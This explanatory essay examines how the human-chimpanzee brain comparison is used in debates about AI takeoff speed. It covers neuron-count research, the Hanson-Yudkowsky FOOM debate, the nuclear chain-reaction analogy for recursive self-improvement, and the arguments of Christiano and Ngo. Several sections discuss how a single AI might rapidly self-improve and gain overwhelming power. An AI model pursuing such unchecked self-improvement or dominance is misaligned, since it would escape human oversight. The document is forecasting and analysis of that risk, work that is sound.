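# The human-chimpanzee brain comparison in debates about AI takeoff

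## Neuron counts in chimpanzees and humans, and the question about AI

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, around three times the chimpanzee's roughly 28 billion, but the difference in achievements is much larger. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, farm, write, run cities and have landed on the Moon. People debating artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this mismatch as evidence about how abruptly machines might become powerful. A modest change in a brain seems to have had enormous consequences, so a modest change in a computer system might too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned of dangers from advanced AI, takes the mismatch as a sign that ability can increase suddenly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects more gradual change, thinks it shows much less. They also disagree over whether size or algorithms made the difference. Christiano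 mainly treats humans as scaled-up primates, while Yudkowsky holds that better algorithms made larger brains worth having.

They disagree about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a continuous takeoff, slightly weaker systems with almost as much impact come before the strongest ones. In a discontinuous takeoff, ability or impact jumps well above that of earlier systems. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures such a jump by the number of years that progress at the old pace would have taken to produce the same improvement.

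A continuous takeoff can still be quick. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski down even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

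Christiano distinguished the two in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), calling them "slow" and "fast". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. In the version that AI Impacts reproduces, an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the roughly 3% of recent decades, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would bring faster world growth than anyone alive has seen.

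The test is only a proxy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily but adds little to the economy until just before transforming it. Output might then double in a single year with no four-year doubling first, which would count as a fast takeoff under the test even though the technology never jumped.

### How the counting works

For decades, textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. In 2007 the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists where these numbers came from. Nobody could name an original source, as Herculano-Houzel (2009) recounts in *The Human Brain in Numbers*. In stereology, the usual counting method, researchers cut tissue into thin slices, count the cells in a sample of the slices and extrapolate.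 This works well in uniform regions but less well for a whole brain, where cell density varies widely.

Herculano-Houzel solved the problem by dissolving the tissue to make it uniform. Every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so counting the freed nuclei gives the number of cells. She tells the story for lay readers in *Lessons from Making Brain Soup*, an article for Scientific American.

Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, applied the method to human brains, each of which took four to six weeks. They hardened each brain in a formaldehyde solution and cut it into cerebral cortex, cerebellum and the rest. They ground the pieces in detergent until little but intact nuclei remained, then shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly. They stained all the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, counted those in a small known volume under a microscope,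 and scaled up to get the total number of cells. To find out how many were neurons, they added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most kinds of neuron but not in those of glial cells, and checked at least 500 nuclei per sample.

The human brains averaged 86.1 billion neurons, with a range from 79 to 95 billion, and had about as many other cells. The cortex made up 82% of the brain's mass but had only 16.3 billion of the neurons, or 19%. Most of the others, 69 billion, were in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and made up a tenth of its mass.

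The human figure of 86 billion neurons is based on the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. The stain misses a few types of neuron, but they are too rare to matter much. Goriely asked in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (*Brain*, 2024) whether anyone really knows the number. Lent defended it against complaints about sample size and method in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (*Brain*, 2025). Lent helped invent the technique, so he is not a neutral party, but others have checked it. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number in chimpanzee primary visual cortex* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) reports similar totals from two versions of the technique on one hemisphere of a chimpanzee's brain and stereology on the other.

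The cortical figure is less certain than the total. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. In each study, individuals differed by 100% or more.

### What the chimpanzee figures rest on

The figure of 28 billion neurons for the chimpanzee is a prediction. It appears in Herculano-Houzel's 2012 paper *The Remarkable, Yet Not Extraordinary, Human Brain*, alongside 33 billion for the gorilla, and assumes that apes have the same relation between neuron count and brain mass as other primates. This assumption has some direct support, since applying the same rule to cell counts from the cerebellum of several orangutans and one gorilla gave roughly the right sizes for those animals' brain structures.

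In *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016) divided one hemisphere of a chimpanzee's neocortex, the layered outer sheet that makes up most of the cortex, into 742 pieces and counted 3.7 billion neurons. Doubling that to include the other hemisphere gives 7.4 billion for the whole neocortex.

| | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
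| Brain mass | 1,508 g | about 400 g | 3.8 |
| Neurons, whole brain | 86 billion (counted, four brains) | 28 billion (predicted) | 3.1 |
| Neurons, cortex | 16.3 billion (counted, four brains) | 7.4 billion (one hemisphere counted, then doubled) | 2.2 |

The familiar "three times" compares a count with a prediction, and where researchers have counted neurons in both species, the ratio is closer to two. That ratio is uncertain because it depends on a single chimpanzee, and using the other human averages would put it between 1.4 and 2.8. A fifth of the chimpanzee's cortical neurons are in the primary visual area, which is unusually small in humans for a primate, so the human lead outside that area is probably somewhat larger than 2.2. The exact value matters little for the argument about AI, and if anything, a ratio of two makes the contrast with human achievements starker.

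Humans and chimpanzees descend from a last common ancestor, an ape population that lived more than six million years ago, and both have been evolving for just as long since. No brain from that ancestor survives, so the nearest evidence comes from fossil skulls. Herculano-Houzel and a colleague used the primate rule to estimate neuron counts from skull volume. Their estimates are 27 to 35 billion for the early, upright-walking *Australopithecus* and its relatives, 50 to 60 billion for several early species of *Homo*, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. If these estimates are about right, a chimpanzee is a fair stand-in for the ancestor in neuron number, though it may not be one in abilities. The threefold gap between living chimpanzees and humans also exists partly because the species with counts in between died out.

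### The scaling rule

The claim that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain is about how brain mass grows with the number of neurons. Within a group of animals, mass grows as the number of neurons raised to some power, which Herculano-Houzel gives as 1.55 for rodents and 1.056 for primates. A brain with ten times the neurons is therefore 10^1.55, or about 35, times as heavy in a rodent, and 10^1.056, or about 11, times as heavy in a primate. These results are sensitive to rounding, since exponents of 1.6 and 1.1 give 40 and 13. For the threefold increase in neurons that matters here, brain mass grows 3.2 times in a primate and 5.5 times in a rodent.

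Primate brains can hold more neurons than larger rodent brains because the average neuron gets bigger as rodent brains gain neurons, but stays about the same size in primates. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has 3.7 billion neurons, while the 75-gram brain of a capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 35 kilograms.

The near-proportionality in primates is called linear neuronal scaling, and the human brain roughly fits it. The rule predicts 94 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1,508 grams, and Azevedo and colleagues found 8% fewer in humans. The fit is looser in the cortex, where humans have 27% fewer neurons than the 22.4 billion predicted for a primate with that much cortical tissue. Deviations of this size also occur in the species from which the group derived the rule. Because the human cortex has fewer neurons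 than predicted, the comparison doesn't support explaining human ability by an unusually dense cortex.

The economical layout also cannot explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because chimpanzees presumably have it too. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 species and found a scaling exponent for the cortex of 1.09 in primates and 1.69 in the other groups combined. This difference arose when primates split from other mammals, long before apes existed.

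The rule relates cell numbers to mass, not to wiring, learning or ability. Neuron density does give the average volume of a neuron with all its branches, but Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point out that it cannot show how the branches themselves differ between species. Wiring changes even where the rule holds perfectly. In a primate cortex with ten times the neurons, only about seven times as many are connected through the white matter, the long-distance fibers under the surface, so a larger primate brain is more locally connected than a small one.

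The evidence linking neuron counts to cognitive ability is limited. Herculano-Houzel relies on an earlier meta-analysis in which absolute brain size was the best predictor of cognitive ability among non-human primates. She also observes that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans about three times as many as gorillas. Yet the difference in achievements between gorillas and baboons is far smaller than that between humans and gorillas. She suggests that ability might rise exponentially with neuron number, or cross a threshold once a brain is already large. This conjecture would explain the pattern, but testing it would require more than neuron counts.

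### Differences beyond number

The longest-running dispute is about the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead important for planning and other complex thought. If humans had far more of it than expected in an ape brain scaled up to human size, that would be evidence against the "just bigger" account. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution* (2016) that the region has about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. On that view, humans differ in the absolute number of prefrontal neurons, with around 1.3 billion compared with 0.6 billion in a chimpanzee.

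Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) disagreed in *Quantitative Assessment of Prefrontal Cortex in Humans Relative to Nonhuman Primates*. Earlier work had often defined prefrontal cortex as everything in front of a landmark on the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two hemispheres. Using brain scans and boundaries based on cell structure and function, they showed that this shortcut misses much of the prefrontal cortex, especially in humans. With the better boundaries, the prefrontal share of cortical grey matter is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and the share of white matter that lies beneath prefrontal cortex 1.7 times as large.

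The two teams measured different things, one neurons and the other tissue, so both could be partly right. The objection about boundaries is a good one, but the grey-matter difference is small. If it carried over to neurons, humans would have a little over 2.5 times as many prefrontal neurons as chimpanzees, instead of 2.2 times. The white-matter figure is more relevant to the suspicion that connections changed, because a neuron count doesn't measure connections.

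Comparisons at the level of single cells give mixed results. *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* found that chimpanzee neurons branch more richly in the prefrontal cortex than in other regions, as they do in humans and macaques, so this specialisation is older than the human line. But *Spatial organization of neurons in the frontal pole* (Semendeferi and colleagues, 2011) found that neurons at the very front of the brain are farther apart in humans than in apes, which leaves more room for connections.

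Genetic research has so far been better at explaining how the brain got big than at finding a new design. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor to anthropoid brain expansion* put forward the hypothesis in 2014 that extra copies of one short stretch of protein-coding DNA increased the number of neurons in monkeys, apes and especially humans. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, from 2021, attributes the human brain's size and structure mainly to fetal growth rates that continue into early infancy because of changes in how a few regulatory genes are expressed. Neither account requires a new kind of circuit or rules one out. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *How Do Brains Vary in Size* gives size less weight and suggests that further molecular changes were probably important. A 2026 review, *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult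 Mammal Brains*, argues that mammals share a common brain plan and that calling the large-brained ones "more evolved" or uniformly "more intelligent" has no clear meaning.

The timing of human achievements is also hard to explain by neuron counts alone. Judging from skulls, humans have had their 16 billion cortical neurons for at least 200,000 years, but they began writing and building very late in that span. Herculano-Houzel, who has done more than anyone to establish the view that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, concludes that the neurons gave people a capability that they turned into abilities only through technology, schooling and passing on knowledge. She also concludes that most of those abilities could be lost if a single generation failed to pass that knowledge on.

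## Yudkowsky's case for a jump, and his dispute with Hanson

Passing on knowledge was also central to Robin Hanson's case against Yudkowsky in late 2008. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. He and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. They called such an event FOOM, a very fast, local rise in one AI's ability, usually through self-improvement. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

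### Human evolution as evidence in 2008

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting FOOM was self-improvement, which he compared to compound interest in his post *Hard Takeoff*. If an outside force improves a mind at a constant rate m, its ability y grows in a straight line. If the mind improves itself at a rate proportional to its ability, then dy/dt = my, and ability grows exponentially, as e^(mt). Starting from a level of 1, with m at 0.1 a year, ability after fifty years is 6 in the first case and 148 in the second. Yudkowsky expected a real AI to follow neither curve. He thought its improvements would either peter out or run away, because smooth growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

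Yudkowsky turned to human evolution because it is the only record of what it takes to turn an ape-level mind into a human one. He argued that natural selection worked on human ancestors at a roughly constant strength and did not need exponentially more time for each further improvement. If improving intelligence is no harder than that, an AI that applies its own growing intelligence to the task should improve faster and faster.

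He also wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a threshold for general intelligence, like the point at which adding the last gear makes a machine far more powerful. But several million years is long enough for many changes, so humans could be the product of a long series of them, none decisive on its own. The decisive change might also have been one of motivation, such as greater curiosity. In that case he would expect no matching jump in AI, although AI might become effective at an earlier stage than human evolution would suggest.

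Elsewhere he condensed the argument into a T-shirt slogan: "We're so similar to chimps in brain design, and yet so much more powerful". He concluded that the upward slope must be very steep, but added that he would not find the slogan convincing by itself.

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have never seen intelligence before. The Skeptic objects that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer suggests that learning might compound during childhood, that a brain might become able to control itself, or that a single missing part might separate walking from flying, but cannot say which is right. The dialogue is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a leap is impossible, but it gives no reason to think that one is likely in AI.

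### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson argued from the history of growth, in which he counted about four occasions when a much faster kind of growth began: animal brains around 600 million years ago, humans around 2 million, farming around 10,000 and industry around 200. In 2011 he said that each of the last three had raised the growth rate by a factor of a hundred or more. If the pattern held, the next transition would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to every month. Hanson therefore expected extremely fast change, as Yudkowsky did, and his forecast could well count as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test. They disagreed mostly about whether one project would leave everyone else behind.

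Hanson thought that unlikely because the gains had spread more evenly with each transition. The first humans displaced their rivals, who could not copy them. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking new land, and half from neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh had an early lead in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. He attributed each transition mainly to better ways of sharing innovations, and AI developers can copy one another far more easily than chimpanzees could copy humans.

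In *Two Visions Of Heritage*, Hanson described what people inherit as a store of innovations held in cells, minds, and the habits of hunting, farming and industry. He thought most of it was "content", many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, and only a little was architecture, the general design that uses them. He contrasted this with a story in which a few geniuses find the right architecture and their AI reinvents everything else from raw data. Yudkowsky replied that this story did not represent his views "even poorly". The contrast still identifies a real disagreement, because an AI in a basement can overtake the world only if a better design makes up for starting with very little knowledge.

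Hanson wrote in 2008 that he had "yet to comprehend" how the chimpanzee comparison ruled out diminishing returns. By 2011 he had his own explanation of the gap, which was that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough to support it, and then the benefits accumulate. Language made human culture more precise and portable, while free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. He also noted that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, and only made their numbers grow faster. One would expect this pattern from a better way of spreading innovations, whereas a leap in individual problem-solving should have brought benefits sooner.

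Growth rates also pose a problem for Yudkowsky's account. He ranked the arrival of human intelligence far above farming and industry because it introduced a new kind of process for designing things. Hanson replied that all three had changed growth rates by similar amounts. Yudkowsky answered that farming and industry both happened with human brains of the same design, so they are a poor guide to what happens when the design itself starts to improve. This is a fair reason to distrust the extrapolation, and Hanson did not rely on it heavily. He estimated a chance of a quarter to a half that the series would not continue roughly as before, and in 2013 called it a "useful, if weak" starting point.

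### The 2011 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry did in their time. Hanson compared a mind to New York, which he said is great because of thousands of small things and would be hard to replace with a better-planned city in the desert. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, a machine with a particular design and function.

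Chimpanzees were Yudkowsky's best example of a mind's design mattering more than its content. They have nearly all the same brain areas as humans, he said, and five million years was too short for major new machinery to evolve. Yet chimpanzees do no science, even in fields where their own experience should help them. Hanson answered that chimpanzees are held back mainly because they aren't domesticated, and that a more obedient chimpanzee could do many human jobs. Yudkowsky asked whether such a chimpanzee could be a scientist. He mentioned Kanzi, a bonobo who learned a great deal by watching researchers try to teach his mother but never came close to doing science.

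Yudkowsky had the stronger argument here, because disobedience explains why nobody employs chimpanzees but not why none can learn algebra. Hanson's case did not depend on this point, however. He granted that something important had happened to humans, possibly in the architecture of their brains, and asked how many more such improvements remained to be found. He argued that an AI that began with almost no knowledge would need many of them to beat the rest of the world, while Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough. The number cannot be determined from the chimpanzee comparison. Hanson did accept that a sharp threshold could arise in one way, through computer copies of scanned human brains, which would be useless until they worked and then as capable as people.

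The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more undecided.

### What larger brains reveal about returns

Yudkowsky (2013) set out his reasoning about brain size more carefully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he tried to determine the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself. He wrote that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but that this "tells us very little" because most of the difference is almost certainly algorithmic. If making the brain of *Australopithecus* four times larger had been enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much faster, since strong selection can change organ size quickly.

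This step is weaker than Yudkowsky made it sound. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and a large head makes birth difficult, as he pointed out. Fossil skulls suggest that the increase in size was itself slow. The biological burden of larger brains could explain the long time evolution took as easily as the difficulty of finding better algorithms.

Yudkowsky also argued from the brain's energy use, which doesn't depend on timing. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscles or the immune system. In a species near evolutionary equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should add about as much to reproductive success wherever the body uses it. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If more thinking would add little to reproductive success, selection will favour a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for the rest of the body. Human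 ancestors evolved larger brains instead. Yudkowsky concluded that better algorithms had raised the returns on brain size, making the best size about four times what it had been.

Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient lighting makes each unit of light cheaper, and people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting overall. Someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less.

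A made-up example shows how the outcome depends on the shape of the benefits. Cognitive work W is brain size multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Both start at 1, and each unit of brain reduces reproductive success by one unit. The brain stops growing when a little more tissue would add no more reproductive success than it takes away. The algorithms then become four times as efficient.

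| Benefit from cognitive work | Best brain size before | Best brain size after | Cognitive work after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2√W (levels off slowly) | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| ln W | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 − 1/W (levels off sharply) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the first row, a brain of size b now does 4b units of work, worth 4√b. The marginal benefit of a larger brain is 2/√b, which falls to the marginal cost of 1 when b is 4. In the last row, the same improvement halves the brain. If the change in human ancestors was better algorithms, the last row describes them poorly, because their brains grew.

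Other changes could have had the same effect. In the first row, halving the burden of brain tissue also makes the best size four, with no change in algorithms. Meat or cooking might have reduced that burden by making energy easier to get. Greater rewards for being clever could have worked too, and the Skeptic in *Surprised by Brains* attributes the growth to sexual selection. The equilibrium argument therefore shows that extra brain became more worthwhile relative to its burden, but not that algorithms were the reason. The conclusion that returns did not fall off sharply is safer, because with the benefits in the last row, the burden of brain tissue would have to drop to a sixteenth to produce a fourfold increase in size.

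Yudkowsky acknowledged that even that conclusion combines two effects, since a larger brain has to improve thinking and better thinking has to lead to more surviving offspring. Better thinking doesn't always lead to more children; John von Neumann, widely considered one of the cleverest people who ever lived, had one. Variation among living people doesn't separate the two effects very well. Brain size correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, but childhood nutrition and disease could affect both. Yudkowsky ruled out only that a brain 25% larger automatically yields superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large without being superintelligent.

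Yudkowsky mainly concluded that human intelligence did not require exponentially more computing hardware, so an AI might also make large gains on existing computers. The evidence does count against the view that the step from ape to human must have needed a hundred times as much brain. It is less decisive about how intelligence generally increases with brain size. A fourfold increase is two doublings, and without a scale for intelligence nobody can tell whether the second doubling brought the same gain as the first or a larger one. Yudkowsky said that the record gives very little quantitative information about larger brains with unchanged algorithms, and that he knew relatively little about investment in brain size.

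### The uranium pile

Although he expected software to matter most, Yudkowsky described how hardware alone might set off a takeoff, by analogy with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked bricks of uranium and graphite in layers. Each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others. The reaction died down if k, the average number of new splittings each one caused, was below 1, and grew if k was above 1. Adding more identical bricks raised k, because a neutron then had more chances to hit an atom before escaping. In Fermi's pile, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

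For an AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. If k stays below 1, an initial gain of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit. More computing power could raise k because every software improvement would then run on more hardware. An AI that had been improving slowly might therefore take off without any new idea if somebody gave it many more computers. Yudkowsky thought that human ancestors might have gone through a milder version of this feedback, in which larger brains made better algorithms more valuable and vice versa.

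The chain reaction shows how a smooth increase in resources can produce an abrupt change in results. But it doesn't establish the value of k for any real AI, and Yudkowsky saw almost no way to estimate the probability. The same reaction can repeat indefinitely in uranium, whereas a programmer, human or artificial, has to find a new improvement each time. If improvements get harder to find, k falls as the AI advances.

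### Whether the gain could happen again

Yudkowsky then took up the objection closest to Hanson's view, that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can share what they learn. On this view, the Moon landing was the work of a civilisation, so it may be weak evidence of what one brain can do. If writing and population explain more of human success, better brains explain less of it. And if language mattered because it allowed knowledge to accumulate at all, no later mind can repeat that gain.

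Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) made a strong form of this objection. It attributed the gap in technology and understanding between humans and chimpanzees largely to symbolic language and cumulative innovation, and called it a "zero-to-one difference" that cannot recur. An AI that learns from human writing already benefits from both.

Yudkowsky replied that communication and individual intelligence depend on each other, so chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also thought humans may be only just past the communication threshold, "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". Speech passes on skills slowly, whereas AIs might copy complete skills and even whole minds. He conceded that the first 1% might still matter more than the other 99%, but argued that the printing press seemed to bring larger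 returns than speech or writing, even though people had long been sharing knowledge.

A related objection is that humans crossed a threshold of generality and can now think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky found this much less plausible. Some people try and fail to learn linear algebra. With enough paper and time, they could carry out by hand every step of a program that simulated von Neumann, but they still wouldn't understand linear algebra. Being able to run any computation therefore doesn't make a mind suited to every kind of problem.

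Yudkowsky argued that every discovery is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that there is no reason for the supply of discoveries to stop at humans. People cannot expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or follow very long chains of reasoning without error. He was "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds were in the past, but admitted that it is hard to confirm or refute such claims using records of past growth.

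This is a good reply to the claim that humans are near the limit of what minds can do. It is weaker support for FOOM, which also requires one AI to cross a new threshold well ahead of the others. Hanson had pointed out in 2011 that the advantages of silicon and editable code are open to every team. Weaker AIs can be copied as easily as stronger ones, so the benefits of copying could arrive gradually and in many places. The printing press example also partly supports this view, because the press's large returns came from spreading knowledge widely.

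Yudkowsky used the comparison again in 2017, in a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls it "pretty compelling" but objects that it rests on a single case, and suggests looking at other pairs of species, such as chimpanzees and leopards. Leopards sometimes kill and eat chimpanzees, so greater intelligence is evidently not enough for dominance. Yudkowsky had accepted in 2011 that he was reasoning from one example, and thought almost everyone else in the debate was too.

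## Christiano's case that evolution was selecting for something else

Christiano thought the comparison with chimpanzees was the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. In *Takeoff speeds* he asked which abilities natural selection had been favouring while chimpanzees evolved. His argument runs as follows:

1. Chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or cultural accumulation, the building up of knowledge across generations.
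2. When a process optimises one trait, that trait tends to change gradually, but other traits can change abruptly.
3. AI developers will optimise for usefulness throughout.
4. The usefulness of AI should therefore rise smoothly, even if the power of human ancestors did not.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, later named this the changing selection pressures argument.

Christiano held that a chimpanzee's daily problems have little to do with the abilities that made humans dominant. There must be some overlap, or humans would never have evolved. But the overlap is small enough that a simple change might make a chimpanzee much better at accumulating culture. Evolution can also start favouring a skill quite suddenly, when a change in the animal or its surroundings makes that skill useful.

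Christiano gave two answers to the objection that evolution always selects for reproductive success, which humans have had a great deal of. Selection cannot favor skills for their value to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing knowledge to the next generation, however much the group gains.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, illustrated the difference between an optimised trait and a by-product with a hypothetical about his own education. Suppose he studies physics for years and then needs abstract algebra, which he picks up quickly because of the mathematics he already knows. His algebra would jump while his physics improved steadily, but nobody would conclude from this that people generally learn algebra in jumps.

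Christiano therefore expected the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee to look nothing like a chimpanzee. Developers would have tuned it for usefulness at every stage. He thought such a system would almost certainly have given its owner an overwhelming advantage if it had appeared in 2018.

### How much one case can teach

Christiano added that the prior probability of his story limits how much anyone should learn about intelligence from the human case. Suppose the story had probability s before anyone looked at the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that, if true, it would have produced the gap whether or not intelligence tends to jump. Then the chance of seeing such a gap is at least s if intelligence doesn't tend to jump, and at most 1 if it does. By Bayes' rule, seeing the gap can multiply the odds that intelligence tends to jump by at most 1/s.

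Someone who starts at 10% and gives the story a one-in-three chance can go no higher than 25%. If they give the story only a one-in-twenty chance, the limit is 69%, so it is only useful to people who already find the story fairly likely. The limit is also higher if the story allows for a large gap but doesn't guarantee one. Christiano claimed only that nobody should be surprised if simple changes could greatly improve a chimpanzee.

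### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the post section by section in a live commentary, which opens the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He said that theories that explain away the few contradictory data points often have low prior probabilities, which in the terms above means he thought s was small.

He also argued that chimpanzees are of so little use because their intelligence isn't general. Building a nuclear plant takes chemistry, metallurgy and many other skills that our ancestors never needed, so no animal could have evolved each of them separately. Humans can do it because brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans happened to work on those problems too.

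Yudkowsky then disputed the assumption that a slightly worse system has almost as much impact. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but less than a tenth of humans' impact, and noted that they have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also noted that no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Bitcoin shows that impact can jump where people want to use whatever everyone else is using, but it is a less obvious model for AI because a slightly worse AI system can still do paid work.

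His most important point was that in the space of possible designs, you can "move a bump and get a lump of capability". Natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them. If that was enough to turn an ape into a human, some small change to an ape's brain must add a great many abilities at once.

This is a good answer to Christiano's claim that we can learn little about intelligence from the human case, because the small change with wide effects was possible whatever selection favoured at the time. But it doesn't address the claim about what developers will find first. Evolution had no reason to favour a weak, clumsy version of general intelligence for its breadth, whereas a company would pay for one. Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He agreed that the path to generality should look somewhat different when people are optimising for it, and cited the language model GPT-3 and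 the game-playing system MuZero, which were broader but shallower than an animal at a similar stage. He also called it "very plausibly true" that generality would first appear in systems weaker than humans.

He didn't accept that years of gradual change would follow. He thought a project with a weak general system could run it on a hundred times more computing power and soon have something far more dangerous. Human evolution gives little guidance about that step, because apes had no way to suddenly multiply their brains' computing power.

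Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it. Some evidence does support that default. AI Impacts called the base rate of large jumps across all technologies "extremely low" and found no argument strong enough to justify expecting them more often in AI.

### Ngo's two conditions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo called Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing". He thought it required that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which he gave a probability of 50%, and that humans would keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AIs, which he gave 30%. If these are independent, the chance that both hold is 15%. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he wasn't sure these were the right questions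 and knew they left out most of what matters.

On culture, Ngo observed that chimpanzees have good memories and good social skills but almost nothing like human-level language, imitation or teaching. Parrots can form words but don't have even a simple language of their own. He considered three explanations for this and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it would suggest about AI |
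|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | A skill may suddenly become valuable once others are in place |
| It would be useful, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% | The human jump came from what selection favoured, as Christiano argued |
| It is too complex to evolve without near-human general and social skills | 15% | Some skills may arrive quickly once their prerequisites exist |

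To support the view that culture is of little use to most animals, Ngo drew on Lewis and Laland's 2012 paper, *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − p) individuals, counting the inventor, before someone gets it wrong. Raising p from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the expected length of the transmission chain from 10 individuals to 20, while raising it from 50% to 55% lengthens the chain only from 2 to 2.2. In Lewis and Laland's model, accurate copying mattered more to the build-up of culture than modifying or combining skills, and inventing new ones hardly mattered.

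As a species' memory or attention slowly improved, its discoveries might thus begin to last. The curve is steep near the top but continuous. For culture to take off suddenly, either accuracy must improve fairly quickly or something else must happen once chains are long enough. Ngo also mentioned the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's theory that human brains grew to handle larger social groups, in which culture might be more useful.

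The explanation that supports Christiano's case starts from the fact that culture requires more than one individual. Language is useless to an animal with nobody to talk to, speakers may lie, and listeners may give nothing in return. Ngo doubted that this explanation was complete, since altruism has often evolved despite similar obstacles by starting among relatives. He still considered it the most likely explanation because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of deliberate breeding.

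Shah thought simple changes had obviously existed, since humans did evolve. Ngo explained that he meant changes that moderate selection for culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years, a small part of the time since the last common ancestor. He offered a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected them to advance much more continuously than humans had, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Shah also asked whether a monkey with a little more culture than its neighbours would have more offspring. Christiano's argument depends on such a monkey having few or no extra offspring, because otherwise selection would have been favouring culture all along.

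### Whether developers will miss things too

Ngo gave his lower figure, 30%, to the claim that people will not overlook comparable changes in AI. Researchers had overlooked such changes before, when the field largely gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. He also doubted that anyone studying chimpanzees, without an example of cultural learning, would have predicted how much it could help them.

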